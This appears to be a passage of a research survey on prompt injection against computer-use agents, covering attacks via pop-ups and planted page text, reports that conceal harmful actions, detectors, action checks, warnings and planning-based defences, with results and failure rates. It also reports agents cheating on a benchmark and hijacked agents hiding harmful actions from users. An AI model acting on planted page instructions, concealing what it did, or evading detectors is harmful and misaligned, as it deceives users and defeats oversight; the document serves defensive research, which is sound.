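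Agents that take many steps sometimes explain in their reasoning why they cheat. Gema and colleagues describe a benchmark by Thaman in which agents used tools over many steps and could cheat on their task by exploiting information they found in files. In 72 percent of the runs where agents cheated, their reasoning explicitly gave a rationale for cheating. This kind of cheating may need more planning than siding with a user, which gives an agent more reason to write the plan down.

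### Rationales that don't match the screen or the click

A rationale can also mislead in ways other than leaving out a cue. In *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator*, Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) require that, at each step, the agent's output be based on what the screen and the user's instruction contain, and that its action follow from its reasoning. An agent breaks the first requirement if it writes that it will press "Add to cart" when a pop-up is covering the button. It breaks the second if it writes that it will close the pop-up and then clicks "Verify".

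A steered agent can still give a rationale that the screen supports and then act on it. For example, if a pop-up asks the user to verify an account, the agent may write that it must verify the account and click the button, even though the user never asked for this. Checking for unsupported rationales and for actions that don't match them therefore can't replace checking for steering. Those checks still matter because a monitor that reads rationales to predict what an agent will do depends on the action matching the rationale.

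Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Say One Thing, Do Another?*, measured how often it does. They ran six open agents on three collections of recorded phone tasks, where each step has a known correct action *a*\*. A further model read the agent's rationale *c*, together with the screenshot and any history, and predicted the action *f*(*c*) that the rationale implied. The researchers compared this with *a*\* and with the agent's real action *a*:

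$$\text{execution gap} = P\big(f(c) = a^*,\; a \neq a^*\big)$$

$$\text{reasoning gap} = P\big(f(c) \neq a^*,\; a = a^*\big)$$

An execution gap occurs when the rationale implied the correct action but the agent did something else. A reasoning gap occurs when the agent acted correctly but its rationale implied a different action. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of all steps with an execution gap, then the percentage with a reasoning gap.

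| Agent | AITZ | CAGUI | AndroidControl |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 3.51 / 9.38 | 2.28 / 8.13 | 8.68 / 3.41 |
| UI-TARS-7B-SFT | 7.73 / 9.44 | 9.08 / 2.57 | 9.18 / 2.45 |
| UI-TARS-7B-DPO | 8.48 / 10.57 | 10.35 / 2.44 | 9.15 / 2.85 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 11.85 / 4.69 | 15.32 / 2.06 | 5.53 / 5.41 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 10.29 / 5.12 | 21.75 / 2.88 | 12.31 / 4.74 |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 12.19 / 5.76 | 18.29 / 2.64 | 10.43 / 6.18 |

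Together, the two gaps cover about 10 to 25 percent of steps. The execution gap is larger in 14 of the 18 combinations. The biggest execution gaps are on CAGUI, with agents whose training hadn't prepared them for its apps. AgentCPM-GUI, which had trained on Chinese apps like those in CAGUI, has a small execution gap there but a reasoning gap of 8 percent. Dong and colleagues suspect that it learned shortcuts during training that go from screen to action and bypass the written reasoning.

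These figures probably overstate how often an agent's words and actions conflict. The model that predicted the implied action matched human labels only 77 to 94 percent of the time, so its error rate is about as large as the gaps it was measuring. The matching rule is also strict. In one example, the agent wrote that it would tap the back arrow in the top left corner, then pressed the phone's own back button. This was counted as a reasoning gap, although both actions were meant to go back a page. Many execution gaps may simply be taps in the wrong spot.

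Nobody was trying to steer these agents, so the gaps roughly show how often rationale and action differ in ordinary use. A monitor that treated every mismatch as a sign of attack would raise many false alarms.

Hu and colleagues took correct steps from recorded phone tasks and turned some of them into traps by covering part of the screen, tampering with its content or changing the user's goal. In a trap, the original action no longer makes sense, and the correct response is to go back, remove the obstruction or stop. Five open models got 4 to 27 percent of trap steps right. OS-Atlas-Pro-7B did best of the five on ordinary steps (64 percent) and worst on traps (4 percent). It seems to have learned what usually comes next in an app and done that regardless of what the screen showed.

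The researchers then trained Qwen3-VL-8B, first on examples of backing out and then with rewards for choosing the correct action and for acting in line with its rationale. Its score rose from 14 to 80 percent on traps and from 60 to 66 percent on ordinary steps. When trained on ordinary steps alone, it scored 17 percent on traps.

This is a large improvement in behaviour, but it is weaker evidence about rationales than the word "faithful" in the paper's title suggests, because the score counts only actions. An agent that presses "back" gets full credit even if its rationale never mentions the trap. Adding the reward for agreement between rationale and action raised the trap score only from 78.6 to 80.2 percent. That reward treated vague rationales as neutral, so an agent could avoid a penalty by writing very little. The caution also hurt performance on ordinary steps when the test data differed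 from the training data. An agent trained on AndroidControl and tested on AITZ improved from 8 to 77 percent on traps but fell from 53 to 35 percent on ordinary steps.

### What the user reads at the end

In the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, attackers generally had to make the agent do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of the final report. The eight computer-use scenarios took place on small, purpose-built web pages, such as a booking system or a content moderation dashboard. The planted text sat in a sidebar, an advertisement or another place an outsider might control.

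A program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action. Then a language model scored the agent's final report from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria. Every scenario included the criterion that the report concealed both the planted text and the harmful action, and some added others, such as misleading the user about what the agent had done. The report had to score above 7 on every criterion. The scoring model did not receive the agent's reasoning.

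Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, writes that an attack counted only if the agent hid it from the user. But 7 of the 41 scenarios used only a check on the agent's action, not on whether the agent hid it, so some of the successful attacks may have been visible in the agent's report to the user.

In the competition, 3.13 percent of attacks on computer-use agents succeeded. That rate covers only 10 of the 13 models, because the other three couldn't read images. Nearly every model was easier to attack when it worked through text tools than when it worked from screenshots. Two exceptions were Claude Opus 4.5, with success rates of 1.1 percent for screenshots and 0.6 percent for text tools, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 16.2 percent and 8.9 percent.

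Across all kinds of scenario, Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts. About 53 percent of those runs also passed the check on the agent's report, which gives an overall attack success rate of 8.5 percent. Among the runs with a harmful action, the share that passed the report check was 42 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5, 37 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 24 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. So even though attackers tried to keep signs of the attack out of the reports, a hijacked agent's report often revealed something or failed another criterion.

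A real user would probably catch fewer of these attacks than the judge, who had a description of the scenario. A user who had asked for a summary of urgent emails would have no reason to suspect that one was missing. Participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging, so they could hold back attempts in which the response exposed the attack. The rate of concealment may therefore be lower among all hijacked runs than among those submitted.

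The competition offers almost no evidence about agents' stated reasoning. The organisers switched off reasoning for every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2, so that models without a reasoning mode could compete on equal terms. When they later reran some of the successful attacks, 30 percent worked on Kimi K2 with reasoning and 35 percent without it. This result comes from one model working only with text, so it doesn't show that reasoning protects agents in general. Dziemian and colleagues, who announced quarterly rounds in March 2026, plan to run models both ways in the next round and to test whether monitoring the reasoning can catch concealed attacks.

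*Will the User Ever Know?* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) splits the attack success rate into covert and overt parts. Suppose a planted instruction makes an agent change the email address on the user's account while buying a kettle. The success is overt if the agent mentions the change in its final report, and covert if it mentions only the kettle. The ordinary attack success rate counts both the same, although the user has a chance to undo the damage only when the agent reports the change.

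Lee and colleagues tested agents that use text tools, not screenshots, on 949 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's. Attacks from earlier papers produced both kinds of success. The researchers' own attack, designed to be covert, succeeded covertly more often than the best earlier attack, by 4 to 12 percentage points depending on the model. An agent can conceal an attack without intending to deceive, because a short report on a long run can easily leave out the part that matters.

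A final report would probably reveal even less about the influence of badges and page position. Most people would consider "I bought the steel kettle for $34" a complete report, even if the agent chose that kettle because it was in the top row. The competition and the work on covert success both measure whether a report leaves out a harmful act, not whether it explains why the agent preferred one acceptable product to another.

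### How much evidence covers screens, working agents and rationales together?

Very little research addresses this question. Tang and colleagues come closest, because they studied agents carrying out whole tasks on pages that contained the cues, and read the agents' rationales. But they had only 96 pairings of agent and design, from six agents and 16 designs, and one of the agents explained itself only afterwards. Each site contained its deceptive design, so the results don't show what the agents would have done or written without it. The agents also date from 2025 or earlier.

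Zhang, Yu and Yang read rationales only from successful pop-up attacks on models from 2024. Liao and colleagues' reruns are more recent but cover only 50 specially selected cases. None of these studies reliably measures how often current computer-use agents follow a page's steering without saying so.

*When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (2026), a newer benchmark, has the clean comparison page that Tang and colleagues lacked. It gives agents the same web task with an honest chart and with a misleading one, and keeps the workflow, available actions and scoring the same. If an agent chooses differently, the chart is the likely cause. The benchmark measures this change in the agent's action. Reading the rationales from both versions, over repeated runs, would show whether agents mention the chart feature that misled them, such as an axis that doesn't start at zero.

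## How well do detectors, action checks and warnings work?

A developer can try to stop the kettle page's pop-up at several points. A detector inspects the page before the agent acts and raises an alarm if it finds signs of an attack. An action check compares the agent's proposed click with the user's request. The simplest option is a warning in the agent's prompt, sometimes with worked examples, which relies on the agent itself to resist the attack.

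Detectors, action checks and warnings rely on different information. A detector receives the page but not the agent's next action. An action check receives the proposed click but has to predict where it leads. A warning adds no facts about the page, so the agent has to decide for itself whether the warning applies. If the pop-up asks the visitor to sign in, a detector might flag the wording, and an action check might flag the click because comparing kettles doesn't require an account.

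### Detectors

SnapGuard, the detector built by Du and colleagues, receives only the screenshot. It first measures how unevenly detail is spread across the image:

$$\phi(x) = \operatorname{Var}_{(i,j)}\big(\lVert\nabla x_{i,j}\rVert\big)$$

Here ∇*x*ᵢⱼ measures how sharply brightness changes at one pixel of the screenshot *x*, and Var is the variance over all pixels. A typical web page has crisp text and detailed photographs beside smooth blank areas, so *φ* is high. Du and colleagues found that pages carrying attacks tended to score lower. SnapGuard therefore flags pages that score below a threshold, which they set so that it flags at most 5 percent of harmless pages. Text-recognition software then extracts the page's text, including faint text, and SnapGuard searches it for phrases such as requests for passwords or invitations to follow a link.

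SnapGuard caught an average of 66 percent of attacks across eight sets and flagged 9 percent of harmless images. It flagged 14 percent of harmless full-page screenshots, the kind of image an agent works from. GPT-4o, when asked to judge the same images, caught 55 percent of attacks with no false alarms but took 14.5 seconds per image, compared with SnapGuard's 1.8. SnapGuard also flagged 53 percent of the WebInject pages, whose altered pixels contain no written command, while GPT-4o flagged none.

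*WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 detectors and found that most depend heavily on explicit instructions in the attack. GPT-4o caught 75 to 94 percent of screenshots with visible planted text. Detectors that read only text caught at most 8 percent of attacks without an explicit instruction. When the researchers reworded the planted forum posts, the catch rate of one of the two best text detectors fell from 70 to 36 percent. Training on web attacks helped only against the attack in the training data. One classifier trained on forum posts from WASP caught 90 percent of the other WASP posts but none of the other attacks.

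A detector can also reach a high catch rate by picking up on something other than the attack. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) points out that neither WAInjectBench nor an earlier detection benchmark pairs each attacked page with a control page that is identical except for the attack. If the attacked pages come from mock sites and the harmless ones from real sites, a detector can score well by telling the two kinds of site apart.

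The training data for *WARD* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a detector that receives the user's task, the screenshot and the page's code, partly address this problem. The researchers placed a malicious message in a page, then a harmless message in the same kind of slot on the same page. They built about 177,000 examples this way and used them to train two small models, with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters. Both models caught every attack in four outside test sets, including VPI-Bench and WASP, and raised false alarms on about 0.25 percent of 7,605 steps in ordinary web tasks.

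Attackers can also target a detector directly, because a detector that is a language model may follow instructions on the page. Cao, Chen and colleagues added text addressed to the detector to both the screenshot and the code of VPI-Bench pages. The larger WARD model caught only 17 percent of these pages before it was trained on such text, and all of them afterwards. In a last round of training, an automated attacker kept rewriting its messages, and WARD was trained on the ones that got through. The attacker then got past WARD on only 3 to 6 percent of new pages, with ten tries at each page.

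### Checks on the proposed action

An agent may ignore an attack on a page, and it can also make mistakes when there is no attack. Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *When Actions Go Off-Task*, therefore examine the agent's actions. Their system, DeAction, intercepts each click or keystroke before the software carries it out. A language model first checks whether the action is an obvious step in the user's task, such as clicking "Add to cart" when the user has asked for a kettle. If it is, DeAction lets the action go ahead.

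Otherwise, the model checks the screenshot for planted instructions, interprets the action, predicts its consequences and compares them with the user's goal. It also receives a short written summary of earlier steps. If it rejects the action, it gives a reason and the agent proposes another, up to three times. DeAction doesn't use the agent's rationale, so it can't be misled by an agent leaving the pop-up out of its reasoning.

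Ning and colleagues ran three agents on high-risk cases from RedTeamCUA and on ordinary tasks from OSWorld. Each cell gives the percentage without DeAction, then with it.

| Agent | Attacks that succeeded | User's task completed despite the attack | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60 → 6 | 44 → 76 | 42.9 → 40.7 |
| OpenAI's computer-use agent | 42 → 4 | 82 → 84 | 26.0 → 30.7 |
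| OpenCUA-72B | 32 → 2 | 48 → 60 | 39.0 → 39.6 |

These are large reductions in successful attacks, with little effect on ordinary work. The check took 7.2 of the 28.1 seconds in an average step.

DeAction also flags many legitimate actions. The researchers tested it on 2,264 recorded actions that people had labelled, 1,000 of them off-task. With GPT-5.1 Instant, the model used for the results above, it caught 86 percent of the off-task actions, but the published precision implies that it also flagged about 25 percent of the legitimate ones. With the slower GPT-5.1 Thinking, it caught 77 percent of the off-task actions and flagged about 7 percent of the legitimate ones. False alarms did little harm in the live tests, probably because flagging an action only prompts the agent to reconsider it. In those tests, the agent ended up with an acceptable action in 78 percent of the cases DeAction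 flagged.

An action check should have more trouble catching steering that stays within the task. If the user asks for a kettle, buying the one with the "best seller" badge fits the request, and so does buying one from a lookalike shop that a planted review recommends. The researchers' own examples of failure include planted instructions disguised well enough to pass as part of the task.

### Warnings

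In their 2024 pop-up study, Zhang, Yu and Yang added a line in capitals to the agents' prompts telling them to ignore pop-ups, but it had almost no effect. Screenshot-only desktop agents clicked the pop-ups 95.9 percent of the time with the warning and 93.3 percent without it. A second version also told agents to ignore any on-screen instruction to click something, and lowered the rate to 52 percent. For structure-reading agents, it lowered the rate from 92 to 72 percent on the desktop and made hardly any difference on the web. Ignoring all such instructions is also a bad general rule, because many pages legitimately tell visitors to click "Next".

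Repeating the warning at every step worked better, but agents still clicked a pop-up at least once in 32 percent of tasks. They did so in 44 percent of tasks when the pop-up was slightly changed.

Warnings also helped little in later tests. Cao, Lim and colleagues added a defensive prompt to agents in VPI-Bench and found no significant overall effect. Attack rates fell for some combinations of model and site and rose for others. In Ning and colleagues' tests, a warning lowered the attack success rate on OpenCUA-72B from 32 to 24 percent, while DeAction lowered it to 2 percent. Most shopping agents told to ignore a product's position still favoured the top row.

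Zhang, Yu and Yang suspect that agents can't tell a pop-up from the rest of the page. An agent may also accept the warning but decide that it doesn't apply. In one example from *In-Context Defense in Computer Agents* (Yang, Ci and Shou, 2025), an agent told to ignore pop-ups mistook one for a legitimate link and clicked it.

### Worked examples

Yang and colleagues replaced the warning with examples of the behaviour they wanted. Each example has a screenshot, a task and a sample answer that lists anything risky or distracting on the page before giving a plan for the next action. Some examples show ordinary pages, with answers that list nothing unusual, so that the agent doesn't learn to suspect everything.

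With GPT-4o, the examples lowered the success rate of pop-up attacks from 58.3 to 5.1 percent, while a plain warning lowered it only to 53.8 percent. Against form fields hidden in a page's code, the examples cut the attacks' success rate from about 42 percent to between 3.5 and 17 percent, while the warning raised it slightly. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. Examples that resembled the attack worked best, cutting its success rate to 0.3 percent, but examples with a different design still cut it to 6.4 percent.

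The order of the reasoning also affected the results. Attacks succeeded 0.3 percent of the time when the agent assessed the risks before planning, and 5.7 percent of the time when it planned first. In one failure where it planned first, the agent decided to click a pop-up, then wrote that the pop-up was atypical but fitted the task. The written reasoning seems to have helped most when the agent had not yet chosen an action to defend.

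Ignoring everything that looks like an advertisement would also be a mistake. Yang and colleagues left out one existing test because it counted every click on a sponsored search result as an error. In one of the test's cases, the user wanted a particular company's website, and the sponsored result led there.

### Pop-ups that look harmless

Most of these results come from attacks that were openly suspicious or that didn't change in response to the defence. The November 2026 benchmark AdaptiveVPI, by Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, uses attacks that aren't openly suspicious and that adapt to the defence. It has 360 pages based on ten real websites for shopping, travel, news, care and education. Half are for agents that see only screenshots, and half are for agents that read the page's structure. Its pop-ups ask the visitor to prove they are human, sign in, or allow something such as notifications,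 and the address behind the button appears only in the page's code.

The button starts a file download, opens a fake sign-in form, or opens a page that asks for permission. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues divide an attack into three stages: diversion (reaching the attacker's page), engagement (trying to do something there) and compromise. Compromise means the agent requests the file, types into the sign-in form or grants the permission before any defence stops it. A download needs only one click and no second page, so it counts only towards compromise.

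They ran each page three times, first with fixed pop-ups and then with an adaptive attacker. The attacker was a language model that received a description of the defence and feedback from up to ten attempts per page. It could change the wording and appearance of the pop-up within limits, but not the user's task or the button's destination. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in compromise.

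| Defence | Screenshot-only agent, fixed | Screenshot-only agent, adaptive | Structure-reading agent, fixed | Structure-reading agent, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0 | not tested | 89.3 | not tested |
| SnapGuard | 24.3 | 78.3 | 15.9 | 80.6 |
| DeAction | 60.9 | 88.3 | 70.4 | 74.1 |
| Worked examples | 36.9 | 69.8 | 90.9 | 95.2 |
| WARD, larger model | 91.5 | 96.1 | 87.0 | 92.0 |
| VPI-Bench warning | 96.5 | 99.1 | 89.4 | 96.7 |

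The adaptive attacker succeeded about 92 percent of the time on average, but results varied widely between defences. Adapting the attack added little against most of them, because the fixed pop-ups already worked at least 87 percent of the time. It helped mainly against the defences that had given real protection from the fixed pop-ups, which were SnapGuard on both agents and the worked examples on the screenshot-only agent.

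The worked examples and DeAction still gave some protection against the adaptive attacker. The worked examples prevented about a quarter of compromises on the screenshot-only agent, and DeAction prevented about a fifth on the structure-reading agent. The benchmark has no adaptive test without a defence, so these estimates are relative to the attacker's 94 to 97 percent success rate against detectors that never raised an alarm on the fixed pages and so offered no protection there.

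WARD's result is the most striking because WARD scored perfectly elsewhere. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues also ran it on VPI-Bench's pop-ups, where the harmful request is explicit, and it cut compromise to zero. In training, WARD's automated attacker had to write messages that a validator would classify as malicious, so WARD was poorly prepared for a polite request to sign in.

The three levels show where a defence stops an attack. With SnapGuard running, the screenshot-only agent reached the attacker's page in 77 percent of the runs that involved one, but it never went further, because SnapGuard flagged the page. Download attacks need no second page, so SnapGuard had no such page to flag. Every compromise in that test was a download, which means about 73 percent of the download attacks succeeded.

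An attack can fail for reasons other than a defence. Without any protection, the structure-reading agent reached the attacker's page in every run but did nothing there in 15 percent of them.

### The cost of false alarms

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues then retrained the larger WARD model on their own attack pages. The compromise rate fell to 0 percent for both agents. But when they replaced the malicious pop-ups with legitimate notices, the retrained detector flagged 38.9 percent of the notices for the screenshot-only agent and 76.7 percent for the structure-reading one. The original WARD had flagged 1.1 percent. The paper doesn't describe holding back any attack pages from training, so the 0 percent may be partly due to the detector recognising pages it was trained on.

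Suppose an agent meets 20 harmless pop-ups a day, such as cookie notices and newsletter offers. If the false-alarm rate is *f*, the agent will face an average of 20*f* false alarms a day. If the alarms are independent, the chance of a day without any is (1 − *f*)²⁰.

| Detector | False-alarm rate (%) | False alarms a day | Chance of a day without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original WARD | 1.1 | 0.2 | 80% |
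| Retrained, screenshot-only agent | 38.9 | 7.8 | about 1 in 19,000 |
| Retrained, structure-reading agent | 76.7 | 15.3 | practically none |

If every alarm ended the task, the agent would be close to useless. If every alarm went to the user instead, the user would answer 8 to 15 questions a day, nearly all of them about harmless notices. How many alarms are real depends on how common attacks are. If *r* is the share of pop-ups that are malicious and *t* is the share of those that the detector catches, then

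$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{r\,t}{r\,t + (1-r)\,f}$$

If one pop-up in 1,000 is malicious and the retrained detector catches them all, only about one in 390 of the screenshot-only agent's alarms would be real. A user who has dismissed hundreds of false alarms may well dismiss the real one too.

It is hard to train a detector to tell real sign-in requests from fake ones using screenshots alone, because the two can look identical and differ only in the address behind the button. A detector that receives the same image in both cases has to give the same output, so blocking every fake request means also blocking the real ones that look the same.

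Other defences have similar drawbacks. On harmless pages, half of them with an ordinary cookie banner, DeAction raised alarms in 43 of 60 runs with the structure-reading agent and 5 of 60 with the screenshot-only one. SnapGuard and the original WARD raised no alarms in these runs. Excluding the retrained WARD, DeAction was the most effective defence for the structure-reading agent against the adaptive attacker, but it also stopped legitimate work.

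Small error rates also add up when a detector checks a page piece by piece. Liu and colleagues combined several text detectors, which together flagged 2.48 percent of harmless comments. Their test pages held 6.7 comments on average, so the chance of at least one false alarm on a page is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0248)^{6.7} \approx 15.5\%$$

### How far the benchmark's results apply

AdaptiveVPI's main results come from Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Pages that succeeded against it also compromised two other open models, at average rates of 84 to 95 percent, but the larger of the two has only 30 billion parameters. The benchmark includes no commercial agent.

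Zhang, Zhong and colleagues also tested a weaker version of DeAction than Ning and colleagues did. The checking model was again Qwen3-VL-8B, and Ning and colleagues had found that DeAction's detailed analysis gets notably worse with a less capable model. To test detectors and action checks, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues recorded the agent without a defence, then replayed the run and cut it off at the first alarm. The agent therefore never received DeAction's objections or had a chance to choose another action. Testing on replays may not change whether the first harmful click gets through, but it leaves out the feedback that kept ordinary tasks going.

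The sites were mock-ups that showed a pop-up over a screenshot of a real site. An agent asked to find a cheap television had no working shop to search, which may have made the pop-up's button more attractive. Earlier pop-ups often failed when the agent had a better move available, so the rates could be lower on a working site. But ten attempts per page is few, and a more persistent attacker might do better. The benchmark also counts any text typed into the false sign-in form as a compromise, whether or not it is a password.

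### Models trained to resist

Developers also train the models themselves to resist planted instructions. In VPI-Bench, attacks generally succeeded less often against whole-computer agents than against browser agents, which Cao, Lim and colleagues credit to this training and an extra layer of protection in Anthropic's software. But the two kinds of agent ran different cases, so the comparison doesn't show how much either measure helped.

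Saban cites figures from Anthropic's own browser tests, 49 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3 percent for Sonnet 4.6, that suggest a large gain. The first figure is not far from the 60 percent that Ning and colleagues measured for an unprotected Sonnet 4.5, although they had chosen high-risk cases. But planted forum and chat messages still redirected Claude Opus 4.6, a model of the same generation as Sonnet 4.6, in half of the cases Liao and colleagues selected. None of these tests used AdaptiveVPI's pop-ups, so they don't show whether a model trained to refuse suspicious commands would also refuse a routine request to sign in.

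Recent commercial models can often recognise an attack when asked to look for one. Cao, Chen and colleagues tested several as detectors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 95 percent of VPI-Bench's pages and GPT-5.4 caught 85 percent. On the researchers' own test set, they caught 97 and 92 percent of attacks, respectively. Based on the published precision, Sonnet 4.6 also flagged about 16 percent of that set's harmless samples, and GPT-5.4 about 5 percent.

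## What limits the harm once an agent has been steered?

Some attacks will get past any detector, so a developer can also limit what the agent can do once a page has steered it. For the kettle purchase, the developer might set the agent's steps before it opens the shop, keep it out of the user's email, or make it ask before it pays. These measures mostly don't depend on recognising the pop-up, but they also restrict what the agent can do for the user.

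### Planning before the page is visible

An ordinary agent chooses each step after looking at the screen, so text on the screen can add a step the user never wanted. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between two models. The planner receives only the user's request and writes the whole plan, as a program, before the agent looks at anything. The perception model looks at the screenshots but can only answer questions in the plan, such as where the "Add to cart" button is or whether a cookie notice is showing. Ordinary software runs the plan and uses the answers to choose between branches the planner has already written.

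The plan for buying the kettle might be to open the shop, close any cookie notice, find a kettle under $40, add it to the cart and check out. A pop-up demanding a file of bank details would fail, however persuasive it was, because the plan has no upload step and the perception model can't add one.

The drawback is that the planner has to anticipate everything that might appear. Plans averaged 213 lines of code and about 40 branches, and a typical run left roughly half of its plan unused. The system needed 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent.

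Its headline completion rates also depend on repeated attempts. With the small open model UI-TARS-1.5-7B reading the screen and a frontier model planning, it completed 29 percent of OSWorld's desktop tasks when allowed three attempts at each, but only about 22 percent on the first attempt, judging by the published counts. UI-TARS alone completed 24.4 percent. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 reading the screen, the system solved 28 percent in one attempt and 57 percent in five, counting only tasks that Claude could solve unprotected. Repeated attempts are a problem for purchases, because a failed run may already have placed the order.

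### Attacks that use the plan's own branches

The perception model still reads the attacker's page, and its answers determine which branch the software takes. Foerster and colleagues call an attack on those answers "branch steering". Most plans for web tasks include a step for closing cookie notices. If an advertisement imitates one, the perception model may return the advertisement's location, and the agent then visits the advertiser's site while following a step in the approved plan.

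The researchers tried two cross-checks. The first compared the perception model's answer with the page's code. It caught the fake notice in simple banners, whose code labelled them as advertisements, but missed it in HTML5 banners, whose code also described a cookie notice. The second used another model's assessment. This check had difficulty distinguishing fake notices from real ones without disrupting ordinary tasks, and it failed to catch an image with altered pixels even at a very strict setting.

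*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) tested 74 attack set-ups. Attacks succeeded 87.8 percent of the time against the planner design and 90.5 percent against an ordinary agent, so planning in advance gave almost no protection. One group of nine attacks tried to add a step outside the plan, and eight of those succeeded against the planner design too. Those eight successes are hard to reconcile with the design's guarantee, especially as it blocked all 51 prompting attacks from another benchmark.

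Their own system, COBRA, adds limits to each branch. Before the agent opens the shop, the planner lists the sites each branch may contact. If the planner has a description of a site's operations, it also lists the permitted operations and values. A program between the browser and the internet then checks every outgoing request. The branch that closes the cookie notice can't contact the advertiser, and the checkout branch can send the kettle only to the user's address.

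None of 199 attacks succeeded against COBRA, and it blocked legitimate actions in only 4 of 138 runs without an attack. The same researchers designed the attacks and the defence, so outsiders may find attacks they didn't think of. The planner can also set the wrong limits. In a check of 30 cases, its limits were correct in 28, too strict in one and too loose in one.

On WASP, COBRA needed site descriptions to block unauthorised operations on permitted sites. All 14 attacks of this kind succeeded when COBRA limited only which sites the agent could contact, and none succeeded when it had descriptions of the two sites. A shop might not publish such a description, and the researchers' tool for generating them covered every necessary operation in only 18 of 25 web tasks.

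The table shows the percentage of 361 desktop tasks that each agent completed in up to five attempts, with COBRA limiting only the sites.

| Model | Ordinary agent | With COBRA |
|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B (with GPT-5 as COBRA's planner) | 23.5 | 36.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 in both roles | 42.1 | 25.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 in both roles | 51.0 | 38.8 |

The gain in the first row came with a much stronger model added as planner. The other two rows are a fairer guide to the loss in performance, which is between a quarter and two-fifths of the tasks the agent could otherwise complete.

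Even these limits may not stop the agent from overpaying. If the shop's checkout request contains only a product number, the program checking requests can't enforce the $40 limit. COBRA would have to read the price from the screen, where it might confuse the shop's price with one in an advertisement or a review.

### Comparing the pixels with the page's code

An agent that receives both a screenshot and an element list could look for differences between them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?*, tested which source models follow when the two conflict. They left a screenshot unchanged, replaced one piece of text in the element list, and measured

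$$\text{gap} = P(\text{answer matches the list} \mid \text{model reads the screenshot correctly on its own})$$

Seven models read the text correctly from the screenshot alone 85 to 93 percent of the time. When they also received the altered list, they followed it in 30 to 75 percent of the cases they had read correctly (51 percent for GPT-5.4). Two people who received the same conflicting material followed the list 3 percent of the time.

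These conflicts also arise without an attacker, because a price or a clock can change after the list is captured but before the screenshot is taken. The researchers found 42 clear examples on live sites, and four open models followed the outdated list in 38 to 88 percent of them. If the kettle's price rose from $34 to $44 between the two captures, the agent might still go by the $34 in the list.

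The way an agent clicks also affects how often the false list misleads it. Two specialised agents that give screen coordinates followed the list in only 2 to 7 percent of cases, while agents that choose an element from the list did so in 80 to 100 percent. But when the list included an item that wasn't on the screen, two models giving coordinates still clicked where it was supposed to be in 84 and 100 percent of cases.

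In tasks that needed at least two steps, agents that followed a false entry at the first step recovered at most 3 percent of the time, even though everything they received afterwards was accurate.

Zhang and colleagues then compared an undefended agent with three defences. The first was an instruction to trust the screenshot. The second cropped the screenshot around the chosen element, checked whether the crop showed the intended target, and refused to click if it didn't. The third made the same check but searched the screen for the right element instead of refusing. The ranges below cover four open models. "Misled" means the agent followed the false entry, and "failed" includes refusals.

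| Defence | Altered text: misled (%) | Altered text: failed (%) | Element not on screen: misled (%) | Element not on screen: failed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93–98 | 96–100 | 69–95 | 76–99 |
| Instruction to trust the screenshot | 92–97 | 95–100 | 63–95 | 73–99 |
| Check and refuse | 22–38 | 96–100 | 0 | 79–99 |
| Check and search again | 28–43 | 56–75 | 3–7 | 46–66 |

The instruction had worked well when GPT-5.4 only had to answer a question about the page, cutting its gap from 51 to 5 percent. It failed here because the agents still had to choose their click from the corrupted list. Checking and refusing prevented many wrong clicks but didn't get the work done. Only searching again reduced both wrong clicks and unfinished work. It took about two extra model calls per action on simple pages and three to five on crowded phone screens, where it repaired only some of the errors.

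All this protects the kettle purchase from an outdated price or a mislabelled button. It wouldn't help with the account pop-up, which appears in both the screenshot and the list. Someone who controls the page can also make them match, as in the case of the HTML5 banners.

### Clicks that land on something else

An agent can also choose the right button but click the wrong one. *Visual Confused Deputy* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a security problem. A "confused deputy" is a program tricked into misusing authority it holds on another's behalf. In the visual version, the agent misreads the screen and authorises a click that does something it didn't intend.

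An agent can click the wrong target because it misjudges where a button is, because someone alters the screenshot before it reaches the model, or because the screen changes between the screenshot and the click. *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (2025) describes the third cause. For example, a pop-up that loads half a second late could receive a click meant for "Add to cart".

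Altering the screenshot requires control of the software that runs the agent, which is much more than a seller or advertiser normally has. In Liu and colleagues' demonstration, the compromised software swapped the pictures of two buttons, so an agent trying to acknowledge an alert opened a form for resetting credentials instead.

Their defence runs outside the agent. It separately compares the small area around each click and the agent's rationale with stored examples of permitted and forbidden actions, and blocks the click if either looks dangerous. On 260 screenshots of professional software, the best version caught 87 percent of simulated misplaced clicks and blocked 11 percent of correct ones. It took about 14 milliseconds per click.

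Plain buttons such as "Send" and "Confirm" look the same whether the action is safe or harmful, so the defence has to rely on the agent's rationale. In 20 constructed scenarios, the image check caught none of the harmful clicks and the rationale check caught them all. But the harmful rationales were explicit about their purpose, such as sending stolen keys. An agent steered by the kettle page's pop-up may give a rationale with no such warning sign. The defence also judges each click separately, so it can't detect a harmful sequence of individually harmless clicks.

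### Keeping websites apart

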